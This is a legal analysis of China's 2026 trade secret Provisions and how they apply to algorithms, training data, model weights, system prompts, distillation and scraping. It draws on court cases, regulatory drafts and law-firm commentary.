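The same note draws attention to the exemptions for former employees' general skills and for reports of wrongdoing, which limit what employers can demand.

Faegre Drinker's *China Issued New Regulations to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026), published six days earlier, also welcomed the change that made it easier to file a complaint. Under the old rules, an owner had to show that the accused was using similar information, which was almost impossible without seeing the accused's files. An owner can now begin with leads, and inspectors can look for the similar information themselves. The firm therefore expected more and more owners to turn to regulators.

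Faegre Drinker also warns that a corrupt official or a well-connected complainant could use an investigation under the same powers to get at a legitimate owner's secrets. Chinese companies could suffer from this too. Inspectors need no judicial warrant to enter a company's premises, copy its data or seize its property. The company must cooperate and, according to the firm, can do almost nothing to keep inspectors out of its computer systems unless it has clear evidence that they are breaking the law.

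The firm also describes a risk specific to multinationals. Suppose a German manufacturer sues a former Chinese partner in Germany for copying its designs. The partner responds by complaining to the Shanghai regulator that the manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary stole one of the partner's trade secrets. With preliminary evidence and some leads, the partner may get the regulator to open an investigation, and inspectors could then copy the subsidiary's records and seize equipment. Even if they find no infringement, the disruption could push the manufacturer to settle in Germany. Article 17 forbids abuse of the right to complain, but the subsidiary would have to persuade the regulator that the complaint was abusive.

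The Chinese firm Zhong Lun is more concerned with how well companies prepare. In *Protected, or Exposed?*, it writes that "the law is the same net for everyone," meaning that companies without a protection system may be caught in it themselves. It uses two civil cases to show how preparation helps. The Chinese subsidiary of a German company won against a former employee in Beijing because it could document repeated breaches of its confidentiality policies. A chemical company in Jiaxing won about RMB 159 million in 2021, which Zhong Lun attributes to the company's ability to reduce its claim to six specific technical points and match each to its drawings. A multinational with poor records would find it hard to use Article 20.

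### Where the readings fit together and where they part

Several of these readings can be true at once. SAMR and Cohen agree that the old rules were out of date and that Chinese technology companies need better protection, though they differ on how much the new text changes. Cohen mainly explains where the Provisions came from, while Bloomberg and AFP describe the policy the Provisions now serve. Officials can draft a rule over many years for domestic reasons and then find it useful in a newer dispute with the United States. China Daily itself placed the Provisions in the context of "intensifying competition in artificial intelligence".

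The readings disagree more sharply over whether the rules protect the owner's decisions or the state's. A trade secret's owner can normally choose to license it to a foreign company, whereas export controls and investment rules let the state block the deal. If the Provisions only help owners act against theft, they may stop leaks, but they give regulators no grounds to block a transfer that the owner wants. In that case, Bloomberg and AFP could still be right about the government's motive, but the Provisions would be a limited means of keeping technology in China.

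The lawyers' hopes and fears both come from Article 23, because inspectors who can search a thief's office on a foreign company's behalf can also search the foreign company's own office. These powers conflict with SAMR's promise to protect all companies only if regulators apply them unevenly.

Six questions of fact separate the readings:

- Did data and algorithms lack protection before June 2026? Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences whom Cheng quoted, said the Provisions had formally brought them into the framework for the first time. Cohen's point about rank implies that the statute must already have covered them.
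- How much of an AI system do the rules reach? Euronews reported that they "explicitly mention AI", but the list it quoted contains data, algorithms, programs and code. Fujian Daily counted training data as well.
- Do they reduce the flow of technology out of China, beyond the thefts that owners would want to stop anyway?
- Will regulators use them often? SAMR says they have better tools and Faegre Drinker expects more complaints, but Cohen describes a route that owners have long neglected.
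- Do foreign companies get the same protection as Chinese ones, or do they face more risk from investigations than they gain from the remedy?
- Can regulators punish employees who take secrets to a new job without discouraging ordinary job changes and reports of wrongdoing?

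## Whether protection for data and algorithms is new

Chinese courts were protecting algorithms and data as trade secrets several years before June 2026. But Free Malaysia Today reported that the state broadcaster CCTV had described the Provisions as the first protection of such digital assets in Chinese law. Cheng wrote, slightly more carefully, that the rules "explicitly" extended protection for the first time. In March, *China expands trade-secret rules to cover algorithms, data and failed research* (2026), a report from the legal news service MLex, had also presented unsuccessful research as newly covered.

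Euronews went further and wrongly reported that any undisclosed algorithm, dataset or program now counts as a trade secret. Under both the old rules and the new ones, a dataset does not qualify if its owner did not protect it or if it has no commercial value. Cheng's article itself says that data and algorithms do not become trade secrets automatically.

### The Supreme People's Court's list of 2020

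The Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects technical, business and other commercial information without listing examples, so whether it covers an algorithm depends on what "technical information" means. In Article 1 of its 2020 interpretation for civil cases, the Supreme People's Court allowed judges to treat algorithms, data, computer programs and related documents as technical information, alongside older categories such as formulas, materials and processes. The article also lists data as a kind of business information.

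Article 5 of the Provisions has almost the same list. SAMR added "code" and left out software documents, the steps of a method, components and the propagation material of new plant varieties. It also removed tender documents from the business list. These omissions should not remove anyone's protection, because both lists end with "and other information" (等信息) and the statutory definition is unchanged.

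SAMR's wording is slightly firmer than the Court's. The Court wrote that judges "may find" (可以认定) the listed items to be technical information, while under SAMR's Article 5 they "are" (属于) technical information. In either case, the owner still has to show secrecy, value and confidentiality measures.

Chinese lawyers had considered the matter settled for some time. Xiao and Peng (2024), in *Standard for Determining the Secrecy of Algorithmic Trade Secrets*, assumed that the 2020 interpretation had brought algorithms under trade secret protection, and asked how courts should decide whether an algorithm is secret. Wu and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, say that Article 5 adopts the Court's list and adds code to it.

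So if the delivery company's engineer had left with the prediction method in 2021, the company could have sued and relied on the Court's list. It could also have complained to a regulator, because regulators apply the same statutory definition as judges.

### From the drafts to the final text

SAMR published its first draft on 4 September 2020, a week before the Court released its interpretation. That draft named source code and experimental data but not algorithms. By April 2025 SAMR had adopted the Court's list almost word for word, adding only "designs", which it later removed. SAMR therefore seems to have taken the reference to algorithms from the Court's interpretation.

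| | SAMR draft, September 2020 | Court's interpretation, September 2020 | SAMR draft, April 2025 | Provisions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Not named | Named | Named | Named |
| Data | Some kinds, such as experimental data | Named | Named | Named |
| Programs and code | Source code | Computer programs | Computer programs | Computer programs and code |
| Software documents | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
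| Interim results | Not named | Named | Named | Named |
| Failed experiments | Not named | Not named | Not named | Named |
| How to compare two programs | Specific article | General factors only | Specific article | No article |

Since the final text has no article on comparing programs, regulators may use the general factors the Court gave judges in 2020. These include how far the two sides' information differs, whether people in the field would easily have thought of the differences, and whether the information has the same purpose and effect.

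SAMR also dropped two provisions of the 2025 draft that bear on data. One required secrets involving data processing to comply with data security law, which applies anyway. The other denied protection to secrets that break the law and harm national or public interests. Without the second provision, a regulator has no express ground in the Provisions for refusing to protect, say, a dataset the owner collected illegally.

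Several procedural changes probably matter more to a software company than the word "code". The draft required a complainant to provide preliminary evidence of infringement, while the final text requires only specific leads. SAMR also dropped an article that would have let regulators turn away a complaint while the owner's lawsuit was pending. The draft kept the 1995 wording under which an accused company could lose for failing or refusing to prove a lawful source. The final text makes an exception where evidence shows a lawful source, but does not specify who must produce that evidence.

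### Court cases before June 2026

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court was the first in China to protect an algorithm as a trade secret, in a 2021 case. Zhisou (智搜), an internet company, had developed an app and an AI writing program that tracked topics, summarised articles and recommended content to each user. It claimed the recommendation algorithm as a trade secret. The defendant, Guangsu Woniu (光速蜗牛), had some of the same people on its development team. According to Wu and Zheng, it used a substantially identical algorithm to raise money and launch a competing app.

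The court rejected Guangsu Woniu's argument that the algorithm could not be secret because it was built from published models. Zhisou had tested ten thousand or more algorithms before settling on a combination in which the models did not interfere with one another. The court held that the choice and weighting of the models were the product of that work, were not publicly known and gave Zhisou a commercial advantage. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Sheng and Ke, 2026) explains that the court was not giving anyone control over a single mathematical method.

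On 6 January 2025 the Supreme People's Court published eight typical cases on technological innovation, including the Shenzhen case. The Court issues typical cases to guide lower courts. In its commentary, the Court called algorithms a key foundation for AI and said that the results of developing them can be trade secrets.

Xiao and Peng argue that the Shenzhen court was wrong to treat Zhisou's efforts to guard its algorithm as part of the evidence that it was secret, because a company can guard something that everyone in the field already knows. Almost every company protects its source code, so this reasoning would make nearly any algorithm a secret. The criticism is fair, but it concerns whether Zhisou's algorithm passed the test, and Xiao and Peng do not dispute that an algorithm can pass it.

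In a 2022 case over a compilation of oil data, the Supreme People's Court held that an organised collection of publicly accessible data can be a trade secret (Zhao, Zhang and Ma, *Trade Secrets 2025*, 2025). Although anyone might be able to find the individual figures, the owner had a claim if the complete database remained confidential and outsiders could not obtain it as a whole. The ruling fits Article 4 of the 2020 interpretation, from which SAMR took the rule on reworked public information in Article 6 of the Provisions.

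The word "code" in the rules also had a precedent. In a 2021 case about an e-commerce mini program (a small app that runs inside a larger one), the Supreme People's Court confirmed that source code can be a trade secret. According to Zhao and colleagues, the court also said that when developers write different code for the same function, each version can qualify separately.

The case closest to present-day AI concerned software that recognises where a fingertip is pointing on a page, so that a device can read the text aloud. The plaintiff, called Ling (翎某) in the published accounts, claimed as trade secrets the code it used to train the software and a database of nearly a million labelled images. It had signed confidentiality agreements with staff and controlled access to the code and database through GitLab, a system for managing code. Its chief technology officer, who was also a shareholder,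 left and founded a company, Zhi (纸某), and three core developers followed. Less than two months after its founding, Zhi was supplying fingertip recognition for another company's learning tablet.

Zhi said that it had developed the technology itself from open-source code, but the Supreme People's Court did not believe it. The Court considered the hard part to be combining open-source code into a first model and then training it on large amounts of data. Ling had needed a year and five months, and the Court found it contrary to ordinary experience that Zhi had done all of this in under two months. Ling had no access to Zhi's source code, so the Court compared what the two products did (Zhao and Jiang, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). It then required Zhi to prove that it had developed the technology independently. Zhi could not adequately document its work or show a lawful source for its training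 data, so the Court reversed the lower ruling and held Zhi and its staff jointly liable for damages.

The judgment dates from 22 August 2025, according to a table of published cases on China IPR (2026). Wu and Zheng give 25 December, but the judgment had already been published by then. MLex's *Chinese company wins appeal to protect trade secrets involving deep-learning algorithms* appears to describe the same case, as a dispute between two Shanghai firms. Quan et al. call it the Court's first ruling that training code and databases for deep learning can be trade secrets, which would put the first such ruling nine months before the Provisions took effect.

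Trade secret claims over data did not always succeed. One company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech, and another offered 200 hours of it as a free download to attract users to its website. Both courts that heard the case accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. A Beijing court of first instance treated the 200 hours as one, but the appeal court found that they were no longer secret because the owner had published a download channel and training method on its own website before the other company acted. The appeal court still found unfair competition under the general clause of the statute.

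### Failed experiments, the secrecy test and hacking

Failed experiments could be protected from 2017, when the legislature dropped the requirement that trade secrets have practical utility. In a 2021 case that Sheng and Ke describe, the Shenzhen court protected a manufacturer's process logs even though they did not amount to a definite technical solution. It reasoned that knowing about one more failure saves a competitor some trial and error. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation and SAMR's 2025 draft both mentioned interim results but not failures. Article 7's explicit reference to failed experimental data and failed technical plans is therefore new, though a court had already reached the same result.

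The secrecy test in Article 6 is not new, since it repeats Article 3 of the Court's interpretation. SAMR's September 2020 draft proposed its own test, which would have been easier for owners to meet because information could qualify if it was either not generally known or not easy to obtain from public channels. SAMR had switched to the Court's wording by 2025.

The statute has covered electronic intrusion since its 2019 amendment, and China IPR traces the coverage of digital theft to that amendment. The Provisions add examples, some of which are also old. The September 2020 draft already listed the places an intruder might enter: office systems, servers, mailboxes, cloud drives and app accounts.

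The example about downloading or sending files outside the owner's control is more plausibly new. It appeared later, in SAMR's 2025 draft, which covered downloads to an email account or device under an individual's control. The final text also covers cloud storage, files sent after permission has expired, and any account or device that the owner does not control, including a competitor's. A court could already have found such conduct improper, because Article 8 of the 2020 interpretation treats any method that breaks the law or accepted business ethics as improper. But an owner no longer has to argue before a regulator that the conduct violated business ethics.

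SAMR made one change in the other direction by dropping a provision from the 2025 draft. Under it, hacking that badly damaged the owner's network or computer data would have counted as a serious case, with the higher range of fines. Regulators could still treat such hacking as serious under the general category at the end of the final list of serious circumstances.

### What changed for regulators

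All of these cases were lawsuits. A regulator who received a complaint about a stolen algorithm in May 2026 could act under the statute, but the Court had written its interpretation for judges, and SAMR's own rule was still the 1995 text. That text did not expressly mention algorithms, but its examples were not exhaustive, so the regulator could still accept the complaint.

The best argument that naming these assets matters in practice is that local officials needed help identifying trade secrets. In 2020 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress inspected enforcement of the statute. Some localities reported that enforcement staff found it hard to judge whether information was unknown to the public, commercially valuable and suitably protected. SAMR gave this as a reason for writing more detailed rules.

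Wu and Zheng point out that algorithms were long difficult to protect as intellectual property because people saw them as abstract mathematical rules or ideas. An official can no longer reject a complaint on that ground, because Article 5 classes algorithms as technical information and Article 19 requires the office to open a case when the other conditions are met.

The effect is probably greatest outside the main technology centres. In November 2024 Shanghai's market regulators published a guide for AI companies that listed source code, training data, optimised models, distinctive algorithms and data from failed tests as possible trade secrets. Pudong, the district that helped write it, had more than 600 major AI companies at the end of 2023, so its officials had good reason to learn the subject. Officials in a smaller city are not bound by the Shanghai guide and may never have handled a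 complaint about an algorithm, but they must follow the Provisions.

Listing algorithms in Article 5 can help only to a limited extent, because it does not establish that a particular algorithm is secret. The officials in 2020 were struggling with the tests for a trade secret. Wu and Zheng advise owners to concentrate on defining exactly what their secret is and proving that it meets each test. The detailed articles on secrecy, value and confidentiality measures may therefore help a complaint about software more than the new wording in Article 5.

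The "first time" claim is true of the regulators' own rules. It is also defensible for legislation in the narrow sense, because the statute gives no examples and the Court's interpretation is not legislation. The Provisions may therefore be the first national legislative text to name data and algorithms as possible trade secrets. Wang Peng's remark to China Daily that the rules had "formally incorporated" them can be read that way. But CCTV, as reported by Free Malaysia Today, claimed that Chinese law had not protected these assets before. That is wrong, because the law had already protected them for more than five years. Hogan Lovells more accurately wrote that the Provisions "clarify" what information companies can protect.

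## Which parts of an AI system can be a trade secret

Article 5 of the Provisions does not name models, weights or prompts, but they may still be covered, because SAMR left the list open and several older items on it, such as structure, formulas and methods, describe parts of an AI system fairly well. A developer is more likely to lose by failing one of the three tests (secrecy, value and confidentiality measures) than because of this omission.

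| Part of the system | Closest words in Article 5 | What is most likely to defeat a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code, computer programs | Open-source components that anyone can download |
| Model weights | Data | Publication, or loose access inside the company |
| Architecture and training settings | Structure, methods, algorithms | Research papers that describe the same design |
| Training data | Data | Public sources with little added work |
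| Records of failed training runs | Data | Records too thin to show what the company learned |
| System prompts | "Other information" | Users who get the model to repeat them |
| User data | Data, customer information | Bare lists of names and contact details |

Wu and Zheng point out that AI products combine several such elements and work as a black box, so it is often unclear where the protected part begins and ends. An owner is therefore better off claiming each part separately than claiming "the model" as a whole.

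Source code is the easiest part to claim as a trade secret, but most AI programs are built on open-source tools, and the developer can claim only what it added. The Shanghai guide for AI companies warns that basic data, algorithmic frameworks or a simple combination of technical components cannot count as secret on their own.

Weights are numbers, so they fit naturally under "data". The Shanghai guide, which is only advice, also lists a model's architecture and parameters (a term that includes the weights) among the technical information a company may protect. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, they easily pass the secrecy test. Nobody could calculate them from public sources, and the developer would probably get different numbers if it trained the model again. They are also clearly valuable, since a competitor that obtained them could run the model without paying to train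 it.

A model's architecture, including the number of layers and how they connect, is harder to claim as a trade secret because research papers describe the main designs. But a particular choice of public models and settings can still be secret, as Xiao and Peng note about the Zhisou case.

The Supreme People's Court used similar reasoning in a biotechnology case reported in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. A New Zealand diagnostics company accused a former employee and a Wuhan company of using its process for purifying a protein from white blood cells. The basic technique was public, but the New Zealand company had worked out the exact steps, their order and the amounts of each reagent through repeated experiments. The Court held that the defendants could not defeat the claim by piecing together fragments from separate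 publications, and it upheld damages of RMB 1.8 million. A training method that combines published techniques in a particular order, with particular settings, should qualify as a trade secret on the same reasoning.

Records of failed training runs can qualify as trade secrets, as can records of other failed experiments. The developer needs to have written down what it tried and what went wrong, because abandoned files alone do not show that anyone learned something from them.

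The Provisions provide the least guidance on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. Some prompts are a few lines of obvious advice, while others reflect months of testing and have real value. The Shanghai list does not include them, and its closest item is distinctive strategies and techniques for improving performance. Confidentiality measures are the weakest part of a claim that a prompt is a trade secret. If a user can get the model to recite its prompt by asking, a regulator could reasonably find that the developer did not protect it. Once users have posted the text online, it is no longer secret.

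A large collection of user conversations can be secret even though each user knows their own part of it. The company can bring a trade secret claim against a competitor who copies the collection, but it still has the same duties to its users under personal information law. Ordinary business records can also be trade secrets. In one case in the Shanghai guide, an employee of an AI information platform gave a competitor a spreadsheet of marketing costs, and the competitor used it to approach the platform's marketing partners. The court ordered the employee to pay RMB 50,000 and the competitor RMB 150,000, plus costs.

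### A Beijing ruling on copied parameters

The best-known Chinese case about a copied AI model was not decided under trade secret law. On 15 June 2020 the video app Douyin launched an effect that turns a user's face into a cartoon character in real time. Douyin had trained the model behind the effect on real faces paired with artists' hand-drawn ones. On 4 August the company Yiruike added a similar effect to its app B612, and Douyin sued for more than RMB 5 million.

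*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing party committee's office for law-based governance, describes a Beijing case as the first legally effective Chinese judgment to protect an AI model's structure and parameters. The district court awarded RMB 1.5 million plus RMB 100,000 in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*.

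According to the casebook, technical experts compared the two models' output and internal workings. The cartoons matched in overall style and fine detail, and had the same flaws. The models were also nearly identical in structure, in the data of their convolutional layers (which detect patterns in small areas of an image), in resolution and in the functions that determine what each unit passes on. Yiruike said that an outside developer had built its model independently, but did not produce adequate evidence of how the model was developed, trained or tuned. The courts concluded that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model.

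They based this on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on good faith and business ethics, and rejected copyright protection. Article 2 does not require secrecy, so the case does not settle whether weights are trade secrets. Developers can use Article 2 as a second claim if their trade secret claim is weak, but they have to go to court, because the procedure in the Provisions covers only trade secrets. According to the casebook, judges should not overuse the clause, and similarity should be lawful if it comes from research on public technology, lawful improvement or a substantial difference in function.

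A case in the Shanghai guide is especially relevant to models that run on customers' own devices. A maker of gas-permeability testers had put labels on its machines saying that opening them was dangerous and voided the guarantee, and had included a confidentiality clause in its sales contract. The Supreme People's Court held that these were not adequate confidentiality measures. The contract bound only the buyer, who was free to resell the machine, and the labels were about safety and repairs. A developer that puts a model inside a phone app would probably need encryption or another technical barrier, since the terms of use do not bind someone who gets the app from elsewhere.

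### Datasets built from public material

Much training data comes from public web pages. Under Article 6, a dataset that a developer creates by reworking this material can count as secret, as could one that a delivery company creates from restaurants' public menus.

Suppose a lab downloads a billion public pages, removes duplicates and spam, scores the rest for quality and keeps the best 5%. Nobody outside the lab knows which pages it kept, so the selection can be a trade secret even though every page in it is public. The scoring method can be one too. Others remain free to use the individual pages, and a competitor that builds its own selection from them does nothing wrong, even if the two selections overlap heavily.

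Zhang and Hou, in *Future of IP*, read the same rule in the Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation as requiring little novelty. That seems right for a heavily filtered or labelled dataset. A copy of a public archive with the files renamed would still not qualify, because anyone could easily obtain the same data.

Trade secret law is particularly important for datasets because copyright often does not cover them. In the case over 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech, the Beijing Internet Court found nothing original in the selection or arrangement of the recordings and refused copyright protection. But it accepted the owner's data registration certificate as preliminary evidence that the owner held the data and had collected it lawfully. More than 20 provinces and cities have tested such registration since 2022. A certificate may help with Article 18, which concerns how and when the information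 originated, but it does not show that the data is secret.

### Weights that anyone can download

Leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models. Weights that anyone can download are no longer secret, and neither is the architecture, which users need to run the model. Article 15 also lets people analyse a product they obtained from a public channel, so they may keep whatever they learn from the published weights.

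The lab can still protect what it held back. This may include the training data, the proportions in which it mixed that data, the training code, the records of failed runs and any unreleased versions. For a lab that publishes its weights, the trade secret is therefore mostly the way it makes models. An engineer who leaves with the training code takes secret information, which is not true of a copy of the released weights. Leaking the weights a week before their planned release is still an infringement, because secrecy under Article 6 is assessed at the time of the act, though the loss may be small.

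A lab that publishes weights under a licence may also have an unfair competition claim if a competitor breaches the licence. In the speech case, the free download had already ended secrecy, but the court treated compliance with the open-source licence as an important sign of whether the other company had followed the ethics of the data business. It awarded RMB 100,000 plus costs for unfair competition. A court could apply the same reasoning to published weights.

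### What Shanghai's regulators advise

The Shanghai guide tells AI companies to list their secrets, grade them as core, important or ordinary, and give each employee only the access their job requires. An appendix has separate questions for companies that make chips and other infrastructure, development frameworks, models and applications. It advises a model developer to ask whether outsiders know the model's structure, parameters, training data or training method. The developer is also advised to check that it keeps the sources and processing of its data confidential, encrypts the parameters and controls who can deploy the model.

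The guide recommends security measures according to company size. Small companies should start with confidentiality agreements, individual accounts, backups and antivirus software. Medium-sized ones should add isolated networks, two-step logins and software that stops sensitive files from leaving the company. Large ones should also let staff view secrets without downloading them and put hidden watermarks in important systems.

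The advice for small companies is a poor fit for some AI start-ups. Under Article 9, the measures required depend on the nature and value of the secret, and the article does not mention company size. A lab with 20 employees may own a model that cost tens of millions of yuan to train. It could fail the test if it followed only the advice for small companies, so it should also use some measures from the list for large ones.

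The November 2024 edition is also out of date on the law. It gives the minimum fine in serious cases as RMB 500,000, which the legislature has since doubled. It says there is no official definition of "serious", but Article 26 now provides one. It still says the accused must produce evidence of a lawful source, as the 1995 rules did. Its security advice does not depend on these points.

### A stolen model, step by step

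Suppose a lab sells online access to a model but does not release the weights. An engineer uploads the weights to a private cloud account, along with the lab's data-mixing recipe, which sets how much of the training text comes from code, textbooks, web pages and other sources, and in what order the model is trained on them. The engineer then joins a competitor, which releases a model with similar abilities eight months later.

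A model's weights are secret if the lab has never released them. The lab has to define its training recipe more carefully. Article 5 lists formulas (配方, also the everyday Chinese word for a recipe). The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court has protected five soup bases for malatang, a spicy street food, because their ingredients and proportions were distinctive. The lab needs to identify something equally definite, such as the percentages and order of its training data. According to the Shanghai guide, an owner should state exactly which information is secret and exclude anything public, instead of claiming a whole document. The lab therefore cannot claim any part of the recipe that it has published in a technical report.

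The lab can easily show that the recipe has value. It can point to its computing bills and its income from customers, and its records of mixes that performed worse show how much work the recipe would save a competitor.

To assess confidentiality measures, the regulator would look at who could copy the files. A lab that encrypted the weights, limited access to a small team and logged every download should pass. If all 300 employees could download the weights, a signed confidentiality agreement might not be enough. Xiao and Peng argue that a general clause in an employment contract is not a reasonable measure for something as valuable as an algorithm. They also suggest that courts should demand less protection for algorithms than for other secrets, because algorithms are already hard to obtain and use. Article 9 fits their first argument better, because it makes value a factor.

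An unauthorised upload is already an infringement, as with the delivery company's engineer. Regulators acted in such cases before the Provisions existed. In 2021 a local regulator penalised a technician who had collected 523 of an employer's drawings on a phone and said they were for personal study. In another case, a court ordered an employee who had moved 195 technical files to USB devices to pay RMB 260,000 in damages and RMB 240,000 in costs, although it found no use of the files. Both cases are in the Shanghai guide.

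The competitor is liable only if it knew or should have known about the theft. Hiring an engineer from another lab does not prove that. But if the engineer presents a complete recipe in the first week, with exact percentages and no experiments behind it, an experienced research manager ought to ask where it came from. The Shanghai guide advises companies to ask recruits about their duties to former employers, obtain a written promise not to bring secrets, and review their work periodically. Records of these steps would help the competitor, though not much if the stolen weights are on its own servers. Once the lab has sent it written notice with evidence, the competitor can hardly claim ignorance for its later actions.

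The remaining step is to show that the competitor's information is substantially the same. How hard this is depends on what the competitor did with the files.

If it took the stolen weights and trained them a little further, the two sets of numbers should still be close. An expert can write out the same layer of each model as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

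cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Two unrelated lists of a million numbers centred on zero typically score about 0.001 above or below 0, so a score of 0.9 would be very hard to explain as coincidence. A thief could shuffle the units within each layer, which changes the order of the numbers but not the model's answers. The expert would then have to match up the two models' units before comparing the numbers.

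If the competitor used only the recipe and trained a new model from scratch, comparing the two models' weights would not prove the copying. The best evidence would be the competitor's training logs and configuration files, which inspectors can copy. If those files show nearly the same percentages as the original recipe, in the same order, the case would be similar to the soup case.

Zhang and Hou suggest that an owner can cite similarities in interface, function and effect to argue that the source code is also similar, and support the argument by decompiling the program. For general-purpose AI models, such similarities are weaker evidence, because many labs build models with similar abilities from much the same public text. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, as they were in the Douyin case. The Shanghai guide describes how experts should compare structures, ingredients, production processes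 and software, but it has no method for AI models, so the two sides' experts may well disagree about how to compare them.

The competitor can answer with proof of independent development, such as dated experiments that lead to its own recipe. Yiruike lost partly because it had no such proof.

If the regulator finds infringement, it can order the competitor to erase a lightly modified copy of the weights. A competitor that used the recipe to train a new model would have to stop using the recipe. The Provisions don't make clear whether it would also have to delete a model that cost millions to train. Article 25 covers the destruction of products that contain the secret, but nobody can read the recipe directly out of a finished model.

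### Training on another model's answers

A competitor may be able to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a standard technique for making small, efficient models, and a company can freely use it on its own systems. The legal problem arises when a company distills a competitor's model without permission. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how American critics accuse Chinese developers of doing this.

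The Provisions do not mention distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. Suppose a competitor does this by opening a paid account with an AI lab and asking millions of questions, although the lab's terms forbid it. The lab could argue that the competitor went beyond its authorisation, since Article 10 covers exceeding authorisation to enter an owner's servers or application accounts.

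For this argument to work, the competitor must have obtained a trade secret, and it is hard to say which one. The lab sells its answers to customers, who do not normally have to keep them confidential. The weights never leave the lab's servers, and the competitor's new model has different weights. Article 10 covers copying material from which someone could work out a secret, but only if the material is under the owner's control, and the lab has already sent the answers to its customer.

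The lab's terms of service also weaken its claim, because a ban on training restricts what customers do with the answers, while Article 10 covers how they gained access. The lab has a stronger case if the competitor used false identities, evaded a block on its country or spread its questions over thousands of accounts to get around a limit. The case is stronger still if the competitor extracted something the lab had kept hidden, such as a system prompt or part of the weights.

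The competitor might also rely on the exemption for reverse engineering in Article 15, since asking a model questions and studying its answers is arguably a form of analysis. However, the exemption applies to a product obtained from a public channel, and a customer of an online service never obtains the model. Under Article 2, "goods" (商品) includes services throughout the Provisions, but Article 15 uses a different word, "product" (产品), which may not include services. On a narrow reading, the exemption covers downloaded weights and models inside apps, but not a model that customers can only query. A broader reading is also possible, because Article 15 ends with a general category of other acts that are not infringement.

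Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* finds that the exception for reverse engineering weakens trade secret claims over distillation in the United States. The exception is less certain in China, but a competitor that took no secret may not need it. Ordinary distillation through a paid account therefore probably does not infringe the Provisions. The lab would have a better claim for breach of contract, but only against the customer who accepted the terms. If a reseller bought the answers and passed them on, the contract might not bind the company that trained on them.

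### Scraping and the 2025 data clause

The 2025 amendment to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law added a rule that protects data whether or not it is secret. Article 13 prohibits a business from obtaining or using another business's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion, evading or breaking technical controls, or other improper means, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition.

The clause fits large-scale distillation better than the Provisions do. Using false accounts looks like fraud, and getting around a usage limit looks like evading a technical control. It is unclear whether a model's answers are data that the lab "holds", since the lab produces them on request and hands them over.

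Scraping, the automated copying of web pages or app content, fits the clause more easily. It is seldom trade secret theft, because a page anyone can open is not secret, though copying a confidential database from behind a login could qualify.

Courts had already developed rules on scraping under Article 2. In one case in the Beijing casebook, a company had copied a traffic congestion index from its publishers' website and sold the data. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found nothing wrong with the initial copying, because the publishers had put up no barriers. The copying became improper when the company continued after the publishers had told automated programs to stay away. Selling the data without permission and without developing it further was also improper. The court upheld an award of RMB 12 million.

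In another case, a company copied more than 50,000 short videos, along with users' comments, and showed them on its own app. It had to pay RMB 5 million. The casebook's commentary adds that lawful access does not make every later use lawful, and that judges should ask whether the new service replaces the original one.

A lab that scrapes training data is therefore safest using open pages whose owners have not objected. Training a model is closer to developing the data further than to reselling it, which should help the lab unless the model substitutes for the website it was trained on. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, consider scraping risky on similar grounds and add that copying protected works to a server for training may well infringe copyright.

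These risks can make a scraped dataset awkward to defend as a trade secret. If an engineer steals it, the lab has to explain to the market regulator how it obtained the data, and that regulator also enforces the data clause.

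## Whether the Provisions keep technology in China

The Provisions do not stop a Chinese company from selling its own technology to a foreign buyer. Article 10 forbids taking a secret without authorisation, and Article 12 forbids disclosing one in breach of a duty to its holder. If the owner agrees to a transfer, there is no infringement.

The articles that define infringement contain no reference to the recipient's location. Suppose a company in Singapore wants the delivery company's prediction method. If the delivery company licenses the code, or moves its own engineers and servers to Singapore, a market regulator has no case under the Provisions. If an engineer sends the code there without permission, the regulator has the same case it would have if the code had gone to a rival in Hangzhou.

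Article 16 encourages anyone to report infringements, so a regulator might hear about a transfer from someone other than the owner. The regulator would still have to find an infringement, and there normally isn't one if the owner consented to the transfer.

Stronger trade secret protection could even increase the flow of technology abroad. A company risks less by sharing a process with a foreign research partner if it can take legal action against anyone who leaks it.

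### The measures that restrict owners

The Chinese government has other ways to block a transfer that the owner wants.

| Measure | Issuer and date | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment rules (Order No. 837) | State Council, released 1 June 2026 | Moving export-controlled technology abroad through an investment | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports | MOFCOM and the science ministry, adjusted July 2025 | Exporting listed technology | In force |
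| Draft revision of the catalogue | The same ministries, 16 October 2026 | Exporting 40 more technologies | Comments closed 15 November; temporary registration began 16 October |
| Manus order | National Development and Reform Commission, 27 April 2026 | Meta's purchase of Manus | Parties ordered to withdraw |
| Travel approval for AI staff | Unnamed agencies, reported 26 May 2026 | Foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies | Known from anonymous sources |
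| Exit and entry rules (Decree No. 841) | State Council, 22 July 2026 | Leaving China after certain export violations | In force since 15 September 2026 |

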